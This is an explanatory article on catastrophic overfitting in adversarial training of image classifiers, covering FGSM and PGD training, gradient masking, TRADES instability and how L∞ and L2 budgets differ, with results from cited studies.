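# Catastrophic overfitting beyond single-step L∞ image training

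## What is catastrophic overfitting, and how is it recognised?

Catastrophic overfitting is a failure of adversarial training, one of the most reliable methods for making neural networks resist deliberately altered inputs. Partway through training, often within a single pass through the data, the network loses almost all of its resistance to strong attacks. It still correctly classifies the altered inputs generated during training, so the failure does not show up in the training loss. Researchers first described the problem in image classifiers, and most of the evidence still comes from them.

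### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly in order to make a network misclassify it. In a photograph the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial training makes such changes to the training inputs and fits the network to the changed versions. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write the task as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

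min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ its correct label, f the network and θ its weights. The loss ℓ rises as the network's answer gets worse. δ is the change to the input, and Δ is the threat model, the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximisation looks for the most damaging allowed change to each input, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that even this change does little damage.

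Most work defines the threat model as all changes whose size, measured by a chosen Lp norm, is at most a budget ε. The norms measure size differently.

| Limit | Size of a change | What a budget of ε permits |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest change to any single input value | a change to every value, each by at most ε |
| L2 | the Euclidean length of the change, √(Σⱼ δⱼ²) | a faint change everywhere or a stronger one in fewer places |
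| L1 | the sum of the absolute changes | a total of ε, which the attacker may spend on a handful of values |
| L0 | the number of changed pixels | any change at all to at most ε pixels |

The usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour images in ten classes, is 8/255. This lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Finding the worst change exactly is an NP-hard problem, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out, so in practice training relies on an approximation, the training attack. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

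δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x; θ), y))

The formula comes from treating the loss as linear near x. If g is the gradient of the loss at x, a small perturbation δ changes the loss by about Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ. Under an L∞ limit, each δⱼ can vary independently between −ε and ε, so the sum is largest when every δⱼ has size ε and the same sign as gⱼ. One gradient computation is therefore enough to find the perturbation that raises the loss most, provided the linear approximation holds up to the edge of the allowed set.

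Projected gradient descent, PGD, depends less on that picture. It takes smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each one and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y)), −ε, ε)

PGD-10 repeats this ten times, from zero or from a random starting point. Testers often use more steps and several random restarts, or AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of strong attacks. People train against one-step attacks to save time, because each extra step requires another gradient computation for every batch. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) timed both methods on CIFAR-10 under one protocol, and FGSM training took 1,996 seconds while PGD training took 6,954.

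### The original case

For years, researchers regarded FGSM training as useless against PGD. Wong and colleagues set out to show that a small change would make it effective. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested them against 50-step PGD with ten restarts. FGSM training that started from the unaltered input gave 85.18% accuracy on clean test images and 0.00% on attacked ones. Starting from a random point inside the allowed perturbation set, with a step of 10/255, gave 46.06% robust accuracy after 12 minutes of training. Seven-step PGD training reached 50.69% in 69 minutes. When they kept the random start but increased the FGSM step to 16/255, robust accuracy fell back to 0.00%.

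The learning curves showed that the networks scoring zero against PGD had earlier been fairly robust to it, then lost that robustness within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), on the training images as well as the test images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. As a crude remedy, they ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training data at the end of each epoch and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. With this early stopping, plain FGSM reached 38.86% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy fell to 71.14%.

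Their explanation was that FGSM from an unaltered input changes each value only by −ε, 0 or +ε, so the network learns to resist only changes of those sizes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by pushing every change in PGD-10 training to a corner of the allowed set, where each value moves by exactly −ε or +ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for unmodified PGD-10 training. Training on corners is therefore harmless if the attack picks the right corner. They also showed that a random start only delays catastrophic overfitting to larger ε. Plain FGSM training held up to ε = 6/255 and the random-start version to 9/255, but the random-start version fell to 0% robust accuracy at 10/255.

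Their own explanation is based on local linearity, meaning that the loss is close to linear near an input. They measured it by taking the cosine between the gradient at an input and the gradient at a random nearby point in the allowed set, averaged over inputs. This gradient alignment is 1 for a perfectly linear loss and near 0 when neighbouring gradients point in unrelated directions. In an FGSM-trained ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, catastrophic overfitting occurred around epoch 23. Within an epoch, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so the single-step attack had been nearly as strong as the multi-step one.

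Andriushchenko and Flammarion also intervened on linearity, which gives stronger evidence that its loss matters than coincidence in time does. They added a penalty for low gradient alignment, called GradAlign, and FGSM training then ran without collapse at budgets as large as 32/255, though about three times more slowly. In a second experiment, they reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies faint noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Both results indicate that the loss of linearity is more than a by-product of the collapse. They don't explain why training moves towards such a filter, and the same search in deep networks found no single filter responsible.

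### How a full step can miss what a half step finds

A small calculation makes the failure concrete. Take one input and one attack direction, the one FGSM chooses, and let t be the fraction of the full FGSM step: t = 0 is the unaltered input and t = 1 the full change of size ε. Let m(t) be the classification margin, the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A positive margin means a correct answer. Suppose that

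m(t) = 1 − 5t + 5t²

At t = 0 the margin is 1 and its slope is −5. A straight line with that slope would reach −4 at t = 1, so the linear approximation behind FGSM favours the full step. But the true margin at t = 1 is 1 − 5 + 5 = 1, the same as at the start, and the network classifies the FGSM example correctly. The network misclassifies the input for every t between about 0.28 and 0.72. At t = 0.5, for example, the margin is 1 − 2.5 + 1.25 = −0.25.

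A PGD attack with steps one fifth as long first reaches t = 0.2, where the margin has shrunk to 0.2 and is still falling. Its second step reaches t = 0.4, where the margin is −0.2, so two steps are enough. The half step is also well within the budget, since it changes each value by only ε/2. But FGSM training never trains on points in that region. It keeps fitting the network to an example at t = 1 that is already easy, so no update raises the margin there.

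Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, measured this shape in real networks. After the collapse, they scaled the FGSM change up from zero and found that test accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full length and rose again beyond it. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) calls this "decision boundary distortion", a term borrowed from earlier work. The network appears robust at the maximum change but fails at a smaller one.

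The dip appears late, however. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli followed one run batch by batch and found that accuracy under PGD-10 reached zero first, while FGSM changes of every length were nearly harmless. The short changes began to succeed only afterwards. They also trained against a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that adapts the length of its change to each input and tries to move it just past the nearest decision boundary. That training also collapsed, but without a dip. Longer changes remained more damaging than shorter ones, but the changes that DeepFool produced shrank until they had no effect. A margin like m(t) is thus one way for a training attack to become ineffective, and catastrophic overfitting can occur without it.

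### The measured signature

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the closest look at the collapse in its original setting, single-step L∞ image training. Pan retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, following the Pan and Yao benchmark's protocol, and tested it after every epoch on 1,000 images held out from training. Within one epoch, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network remained robust to FGSM. The collapse occurred between epochs 19 and 21 across three random seeds.

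Pan then repeated the run, saving the weights much more often, and found that the collapse took about 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, PGD-10 accuracy dropped from 44% to 11% and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00, which matches what Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen six years earlier. The more frequent checkpoints also revealed a brief warning sign, as the cosine began to fall 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. Pan's explanation, that the weights drift in a way that barely changes the training loss, is one of several competing accounts.

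Pan also tested the network with a weaker attack, PGD-3, which takes three steps of 2/255 each. As PGD-10 accuracy collapsed, PGD-3 accuracy rose to 86%, so a researcher who relied on PGD-3 would have concluded that the network was getting more robust. This is gradient masking, in which the gradients mislead an attack although adversarial inputs still exist. An attack is therefore not a reliable check just because it is iterative. Wong and colleagues did catch collapses with five steps on a single batch, so a short attack can work, but the PGD-3 result means that when a short attack finds no collapse, this is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

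Pan also defines collapse precisely enough to check in a training log. A run has collapsed when held-out accuracy under PGD-10 drops by more than 30 percentage points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while accuracy under FGSM remains above 30%. The definition covers behaviour, not causes, which is sensible while the causes are in dispute. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that a systematic and intuitive explanation is still absent, then propose their own.

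The thresholds suit FGSM on CIFAR-10 but exclude some runs that most researchers would count as catastrophic overfitting. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's DeepFool run, accuracy under PGD-10 began to fall at epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65. A decline this gradual need not include a single drop of 30 points. Some runs against L0 attacks do not fit the definition either. Pan reports a run of a more elaborate fast method that kept 59.2% PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images to the end of training. Its test accuracy was 25.6% under 50 steps of PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan counts this as a collapse, but the definition does not, because it uses only PGD-10 accuracy on held-out data.

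Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli define catastrophic overfitting more loosely. In their definition, a network is trained against a weak attack A and tested against a stronger attack B, and after some epoch its accuracy under A suddenly rises while its accuracy under B suddenly falls, on both training and test data. The definition is not specific to FGSM, L∞ or images, so it can apply to other threat models once A and B are specified. What counts as "sudden" still has to be judged case by case.

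Published tables of final results can hide catastrophic overfitting. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 reaches 42.99% accuracy under PGD-10 and 37.28% under AutoAttack, which looks like a mediocre defence rather than a collapse. However, their protocol keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out data. It also averages the weights over the course of training, which delays or prevents the collapse in the averaged network. Both choices are reasonable for comparing methods, but they hide the collapse that Pan recorded under the same protocol.

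A large spread between runs is sometimes a sign of catastrophic overfitting. ELLE, a method in the same table that penalises departures from local linearity, averages 50.74% under PGD-10 with a standard deviation of 3.46 points across three seeds. Under AutoAttack it averages 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would give those figures. Most likely, one seed ended with masked gradients that PGD-10 did not reveal.

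### Robust overfitting and weak defences

Catastrophic overfitting is different from what Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called robust overfitting. Their paper, *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long adversarial training makes networks less robust on test data even when the training attack is strong. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, which trained against PGD-10 with ε = 8/255, the error rate on attacked test images reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Robust overfitting is overfitting in the ordinary sense, a widening gap between performance on training data and on new data.

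Rice and colleagues distinguish catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting by where each failure appears. In catastrophic overfitting, the network has adapted to a weak attack, and a stronger attack succeeds even on the training images. In robust overfitting, the network gets worse under the same attack it was trained on, but only on unseen images. The amount of robustness lost does not reliably distinguish the two. When they continued training a robust ImageNet classifier under an L2 limit, its error on attacked test images rose from 63.0% to 94.8%, and this was also robust overfitting.

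FGSM training can show either catastrophic or robust overfitting, and preventing the first does not prevent the second. Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM from a random start for 200 epochs, and a step of 10/255 eventually led to catastrophic overfitting. Cutting the step to 7/255 prevented it, but test error under attack still rose from 53.7% at its best to 59.8% at the end of training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion similarly found that GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting for as long as 200 epochs, but runs longer than 30 epochs still had a slight loss of test robustness.

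A weak defence differs from catastrophic overfitting because its robust accuracy is low, or lower than a stronger training attack would have achieved, without having collapsed from a higher level. For example, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that adding a random start to their one-step DeepFool training removed the collapse even at ε = 16/255, but the resulting networks were not very robust. Small FGSM steps similarly keep training stable but reduce robustness at the full budget, because the network trains only on perturbations from a smaller set than the one an attacker may use. In such cases a stronger attack lowers accuracy more than the training attack does, but this is nearly always true of stronger attacks. Pan found gaps of 15 points between FGSM and PGD accuracy in runs without catastrophic overfitting.

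### What a new case has to show

A case outside the original setting counts as catastrophic overfitting only if the network seems to have learned to resist the training attack, so accuracy under that attack should hold steady or rise. If the training attack still succeeds often and stronger attacks succeed slightly more often, the network has learned an imperfect defence, which is not catastrophic overfitting.

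A stronger attack must then succeed within the same threat model and at the same ε. Any network fails at a large enough ε, and a network that resists L∞ perturbations may have no resistance to L1 perturbations even if no collapse has occurred. Gradient masking can defeat weak iterative attacks, so the stronger attack must be an iterative one with many steps and restarts, AutoAttack, or an equivalent for the threat model. A gradient-free attack is a valuable addition because masked gradients do not affect it.

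The remaining requirement is that the network resists the stronger attack at some point in training and fails against it later in the same run. Robust accuracy after every epoch is the best evidence, preferably measured on training data too, since that rules out robust overfitting. Comparing the best checkpoint with the last is a workable substitute if both were evaluated with the stronger attack. Final accuracies alone, even if high under the training attack and near zero under a stronger one, are suggestive at most, because a network that never became robust can produce the same results.

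## Do more attack steps prevent the collapse?

In L∞ training on small images, catastrophic overfitting is mostly a problem of one-step training at ε = 8/255, but some multi-step training has collapsed at 16/255. Even at 8/255, ten-step training with TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, can leave a network far less robust than PGD-10 indicates. Much of the literature nevertheless treats the collapse as a one-step problem. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Jana and colleagues, 2020) describes PGD attacks as generally exempt unless a model is designed to obscure its gradients, and *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) still calls the collapse a failure mode of one-step adversarial training.

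### Why extra steps help, and how they can still miss

PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can change direction where the loss curves. In the earlier example, with margin m(t) = 1 − 5t + 5t², a two-step attack with steps of ε/2 reaches t = 0.5 and stays there because the slope is zero. The margin at that point is negative, so the network trains on an input it misclassifies, and the next updates raise the margin there.

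The same attack fails on a different curve. Suppose the margin is negative only between t = 0.15 and t = 0.35, with its lowest point at t = 0.25. The first step reaches t = 0.5, past the dip. The second step then ends at t = 1 if the gradient at t = 0.5 points onward, or returns to t = 0 if it points back. Either way, training doesn't include a point near t = 0.25. In a real network, the gradient changes sign for some pixels and not for others, so the second step leaves this line and may reach an adversarial input elsewhere. The example therefore shows only that two steps are not guaranteed to find an adversarial input.

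Dips do occur at about that distance. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a network that had collapsed in one-step training, using FGSM changes of many lengths. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255, a quarter of a full step of 8/255, but remained unexpectedly high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network resists changes of particular lengths rather than all changes within the limit.

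Extra steps can also be useless when the steps are large. With steps of 0.75ε on m(t), the attack first reaches t = 0.75, where the margin is 0.06 and rising, so the second step returns it to t = 0. The attack then alternates between these two points and never reaches the region between 0.28 and 0.72 where the network fails, however many steps it takes. With steps of 0.1ε, it reaches that region on its third step.

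### Two to ten steps at the usual budget

*Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) compared step counts on CIFAR-10. With one-step training, accuracy under PGD-7 attack fell to almost zero after 19 epochs. No run with two or more steps collapsed, and more steps gave higher robust accuracy. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) trained networks with FGSM and PGD-7 for 200 epochs and measured the difference between each network's outputs on FGSM and PGD examples. The difference grew rapidly after the FGSM-trained network collapsed, but it stayed stable under PGD-7 training.

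PGD-7 is a poor test of a network trained with a similar attack, so AutoAttack results carry more weight. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, started from networks with ordinary training and fine-tuned them for 30 epochs with K-step PGD, using a step size of 2.5ε/K. Their AutoAttack accuracies were:

| Dataset and budget | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
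|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 44.12% | 45.46% | 45.38% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 16.49% | 22.27% | 22.62% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 21.99% | not listed | 23.10% |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 7.14% | 10.88% | 11.30% |

At 8/255, two-step training was nearly as good as ten-step training and took 15 minutes instead of 50. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, it was about six points less robust. This looks like a weaker defence rather than a collapse, since the network kept most of the robustness that ten steps provided. But these are final accuracies, so the network could have collapsed and recovered during the run.

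Ten-step training can also repair a collapsed network. Li, Jana and colleagues monitored accuracy under PGD during FGSM training and switched to ten-step PGD for a few batches whenever it dropped suddenly. The network quickly regained its robustness each time, even without random starts. Their experiments also show that short runs are weak evidence of stability. All 25 of their random-start FGSM runs on a 100-epoch schedule, each with a different seed, collapsed by epoch 70.

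Recent large-scale work uses few steps mainly to save computation. *Generalist++* (2025) trained ResNet-50 and a wider variant on ImageNet with three PGD steps instead of ten and tested them with AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. On ResNet-50, its version of adversarial training, which also trains on unaltered images, reached 65.48% clean accuracy, compared with 64.02% for standard adversarial training, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.92 points higher. These results don't suggest a collapse, but this ε is half the value usually used for CIFAR-10.

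Teymourian and colleagues go further and treat PGD-2, PGD-10 and TRADES as upper bounds for fast methods. This may not hold on every dataset, since their own results show that stability can depend heavily on the data. N-FGSM, a one-step method that adds stronger noise before the gradient step, reached 15.52% under AutoAttack on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, it ended at 1.90%, while their one-step method reached 35.54%. Stable two-step training on CIFAR-10 is therefore limited evidence that it will be stable on other data.

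### Self-fitting and collapse with several steps

*Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest multi-step collapse under L∞. The direction of an FGSM perturbation, sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x; θ), y)), depends on the image x, the weights θ and the label y. The paper calls the part that comes from the image data-information and the part that comes from the network self-information. Self-information depends on the label because each label corresponds to different weights in the final layer. A network can therefore reduce its training loss by producing gradients that carry a recognisable pattern for each label, then classifying the perturbed image by that pattern, which the paper calls self-fitting.

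They tested the idea with random labels. After FGSM training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they gave every image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation for that label, and checked whether the network predicted that label. Without any attack, the predictions should match the random labels about 10% of the time. After the collapse, the attack raised this rate to about 40% with ε = 8/255 and above 90% with ε = 16/255, although it should lower the rate by moving the image away from the label. The perturbation largely determined the prediction at 16/255, but the image still mattered a good deal at 8/255, so self-fitting is a less complete explanation there.

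He and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that detects the pattern. They measured how much each of the 64 channels in the first layer varied across FGSM examples. After the collapse, a few channels varied much more than before, while many barely varied. Removing the most variable channel from a collapsed network lowered FGSM accuracy from 99.3% to 13.0% but changed clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. In a network that had not collapsed, the same removal lowered FGSM accuracy by only 2.6 points. The researchers call this specialization among channels "channel differentiation".

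This result and Andriushchenko and Flammarion's failure to find a single responsible filter in deep networks concern different things, so they need not conflict. Removing the channel destroyed the network's false resistance to FGSM without restoring its resistance to PGD. Robustness returned only when He and colleagues continued training after the removal, and the network later collapsed again. The effect was also less specific to FGSM accuracy in WideResNet-28-10, a larger network with only 16 channels in its first layer. Removing one channel from the collapsed network lowered its clean accuracy by 10.4 points and its FGSM accuracy by 92.4 points.

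Better starting points for the attack may not prevent collapse if a network can learn to recognize patterns in its own perturbations. He and colleagues ran seven PGD steps to find a starting point and then added the usual single step, with ε = 16/255. The network sometimes regained robustness after losing it, but it eventually collapsed.

They also trained with ordinary multi-step PGD at ε = 16/255, varying the step size and the number of steps. With step sizes of 12/255 or more, robust accuracy fell to nearly zero, even with more steps. With the number of steps fixed, larger steps at first raised robust accuracy by strengthening the attack, then lowered it. They attribute the decline first to robust overfitting and finally to catastrophic overfitting. A step of 12/255 is three quarters of ε, the same ratio as in the oscillating example above, but this match is only suggestive because a real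 attack moves thousands of values in different directions.

The threshold of 12/255 is not a general rule. He and colleagues recorded the lowest PGD-10 accuracy in the second half of training, so a temporary collapse counts as much as a lasting one. They also turned off weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, to make collapse easier to reproduce in their single-step runs, and they used nearly the same settings for the multi-step runs. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts's two-step training at ε = 16/255 used steps of 20/255, above the threshold, and still ended with 16.49% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their runs lasted 30 epochs instead of 100 and began from a pretrained network. He and colleagues did not report random-label or channel tests for the multi-step networks, so the claim that self-fitting caused those collapses remains an inference.

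Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained successfully with two steps of ε/2 at ε = 8/255, but at 16/255 they needed their GradAlign penalty to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Ten-step training reached 30.65% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 16/255. Two steps are therefore a doubtful choice at this budget, while ten have worked much better, provided each step is small.

Step size matters in one-step training too. Wong and colleagues found that random-start FGSM at ε = 8/255 ended with no robust accuracy when the step exceeded 11/255. With a longer schedule, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw collapse once the step exceeded ε at ε = 8/255, and once it exceeded ε/2 at ε = 16/255. Both limits are 8/255, so a ratio of step to ε that is safe at one budget can be too large at another. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) grouped images by gradient size and trained on each group separately.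 As the step grew, training collapsed first on the groups with large gradients. A single step size may therefore be too large for some images well before it is too large for most.

### Changing the length of the step: DeepFool

One response is to adapt the step to each image, as Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli did by training with DeepFool. DeepFool estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary by treating the classifier as linear, and they lengthened the resulting perturbation by 2%.

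This training was stable at ε = 6/255 but collapsed at 8/255, while plain FGSM in the same experiments failed above 5/255. In the example with m(t), the margin starts at 1 with a slope of −5, so the linear estimate puts the boundary at t = 0.2. With the extra 2%, the attack stops at t = 0.204, where the true margin is still 0.19. One DeepFool step falls short here because the margin flattens out, whereas FGSM goes too far.

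DeepFool's changes probably shrink during the collapse because it estimates the distance to the boundary as the margin divided by the size of the gradient, so steeper gradients lead to shorter changes. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that the input gradients grew suddenly after the collapse, though these gradients remained almost ten times smaller than in the collapsed FGSM network. They suggest that the shrinking changes also explain why the DeepFool collapse took many epochs instead of one. Adapting the length of the change from a single gradient therefore does not remove the risk of collapse.

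### Frank-Wolfe attacks and the number of steps a network needs

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts ask how many steps the attack needs at a given stage of training. They replace PGD with a Frank-Wolfe attack, which moves part of the way towards the corner of the allowed set that the gradient indicates:

δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γ · ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y))

The first step has γ = 1 and goes all the way to the FGSM corner. After that, δ is a weighted average of the corners indicated so far. If the gradient signs never change, δ stays at the first corner and has the largest possible Euclidean length, ε√d, where d is the number of input values. If signs change between steps, the contributions partly cancel and δ becomes shorter. The distortion is the length of δ divided by ε√d. For a two-step attack in which k signs change, it is:

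distortion = √(1 − 4(k/d)γ(1 − γ))

Here γ is the weight of the second step. With γ = 2/3, distortion is 0.95 when 10% of the signs change and 0.86 when 30% change. Distortion therefore measures how consistent the gradient is along the attack's path, which is closely related to local linearity. It doesn't measure this for PGD, because large enough steps push every value to the limit however consistent the gradients are.

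In FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found that distortion fell together with accuracy under PGD-10. Distortion also fell under a two-step Frank-Wolfe attack on 1,000 held-out images, even though the attack fooled the network on only 16% of them. In collapsed networks, more than 30% of the signs changed between the two steps, compared with as few as 10% in more robust ones. Accuracy under a weak attack can be misleading, as Pan's PGD-3 test showed, but the attack's path can still reveal a collapse.

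They also proved that when distortion is high, the final change lies close to those from earlier steps, so extra steps add little. Their training method uses this to set the number of steps. At the start of each epoch, it measures the average distortion of a two-step attack over a few batches. If the average is above a chosen threshold, it halves the number of steps for the rest of the epoch, and if it is below, it adds two. With a threshold of 0.900 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this reached 45.09% under AutoAttack in 16.9 minutes, compared with 45.38% in 49.8 minutes for ten-step PGD. Two-step PGD reached 44.12% in 15.3 minutes, so the gain over a fixed two steps is small at this budget.

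Teymourian and colleagues propose a signal that needs even less computation, the cosine between the gradient at the attack's starting point and the gradient at the altered input. Training already computes both gradients. In one FGSM run, the cosine began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged.

### Ten steps with the TRADES loss

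Unlike PGD training, TRADES asks a network to predict the correct label on the original input and to give similar outputs for the altered one:

loss = CE(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

CE is the ordinary classification loss, KL measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, and β sets the weight given to robustness. The training attack searches for the change to an image that moves the network's output furthest from its output on the original.

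Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks with a ten-step attack at ε = 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. On CIFAR-100 with β = 3, they compared two networks that differed only in random seed. One had 24.4% accuracy under PGD-10 and 20.3% under AutoAttack. The other had 28.7% under PGD-10 but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2%, far below its PGD-10 accuracy, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

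They called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least eight points. The number of unstable runs on CIFAR-100, out of ten for each setting at a learning rate of 0.1, depended heavily on β and the batch size:

| Weight of robustness | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| β = 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
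| β = 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate also helped. With β = 3 and batches of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.05 and none at 0.01. Instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run in six at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, all three runs at β = 3 were unstable. Reducing the learning rate during training did not remove the instability on CIFAR-100 at β = 1, where all three runs were unstable and averaged 28.8% accuracy under PGD-10 and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

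The change within a run resembles catastrophic overfitting. Li, Liang and colleagues used a linear approximation to estimate how much further the loss could rise from the point where the attack stopped. In an unstable run, this estimate jumped at epoch 102, while accuracy under PGD-10 barely moved. Accuracy on the training attack's examples rose towards clean accuracy and in some epochs exceeded it. In the batches where instability began, the gradient of the KL term spiked but that of the classification loss did not, so the researchers attribute the instability to the pressure to match the model's outputs on clean and adversarial examples.

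They call the problem robustness overestimation, and the evidence does not fully meet the standard for a demonstrated collapse. The AutoAttack results come from selected checkpoints, so they don't show whether accuracy fell from epoch to epoch, and the network keeps some real robustness in the CIFAR-100 runs at β = 3. Still, the sudden jump, the high accuracy under the training attack and the comparison with stable seeds make a collapse more likely than a weak defence. Selecting the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy worsens the overestimation, because masking raises PGD-10 accuracy.

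Some unstable runs recovered on their own after a batch that caused an unusually large update. Li, Liang and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever their measure crossed a threshold. Average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in stable runs. The unstable state is therefore reversible, as is collapse under FGSM, which Li, Jana and colleagues repaired with a few batches of PGD training.

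### Safe, unsafe and untested combinations

The evidence for L∞ image classifiers supports different conclusions at different budgets. "Stable" here means only that no collapse appeared in the experiments cited.

| Budget and data | Training attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255, ImageNet | PGD, 3 steps | Stable in *Generalist++*, judged by final accuracy |
| 8/255, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 2 to 10 steps | Stable; Tsiligkaridis and Roberts confirm with AutoAttack after 30 epochs |
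| 8/255, CIFAR-10 | DeepFool, 1 step | Collapse in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli |
| 8/255, CIFAR-100 | TRADES, 10 steps | Often unstable at β = 1 or 3, rarely at β = 6, in Li, Liang and colleagues |
| 16/255, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 2 steps | Collapse without GradAlign in Andriushchenko and Flammarion; weak but not collapsed in Tsiligkaridis and Roberts |
| 16/255, CIFAR-10 | PGD, several steps of 12/255 or more | Collapse in He and colleagues, whatever the number of steps |
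| 16/255, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 10 steps of 4/255 | Stable over 30 epochs in Tsiligkaridis and Roberts |

None of these experiments trains on ImageNet at 8/255 with two or three steps and runs AutoAttack throughout training. Long two-step runs also lack these tests, which matters because random-start FGSM can look stable for 30 epochs and collapse later. Few experiments cover two to five steps between 8/255 and 16/255, and the results at 16/255 disagree enough that step size, weight decay and training length need separate tests. The stable results also do not carry over to other threat models, since ten-step training can collapse under an L1 limit and twenty-step training can fail under an L0 limit.

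## Why does training collapse less readily under L2 than under L∞?

One-step training can also collapse under an L2 limit, but the known cases on CIFAR-10 involve budgets three to four times the usual one. At ordinary budgets, the L2 step is short and points along the gradient. The L∞ step is much longer and mostly changes input values that barely affect the loss. These differences suggest two explanations of the collapse, one based on the step's length and the other on its direction.

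### Two steps from the same gradient

Both one-step attacks maximise the linear estimate of how much the loss rises, Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ, where g is the input gradient. Under an L∞ limit the best choice is FGSM, δ = ε · sign(g), and the estimated rise is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of g. An L2 limit instead restricts the Euclidean length of the whole change. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that value only when δ points along g. The best L2 step is therefore

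δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

with an estimated rise of ε‖g‖₂. This step changes each value in proportion to its gradient, while FGSM changes every value by ε however small its gradient is.

The angle between the two directions follows from the same quantities. The dot product of g and sign(g) is ‖g‖₁, and the length of sign(g) is √d when none of the d entries is exactly zero. So

cos(angle) = ‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂)

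A CIFAR-10 image has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3072 values. Suppose that 300 gradient entries have the same size a, and that the other 2772 are tiny but nonzero. Then ‖g‖₁ is about 300a, ‖g‖₂ is about √300 · a, and the cosine between the gradient and the FGSM step is about √(300/3072), or 0.31. About 90% of the squared length of the FGSM step comes from the 2772 values where the gradient is close to zero.

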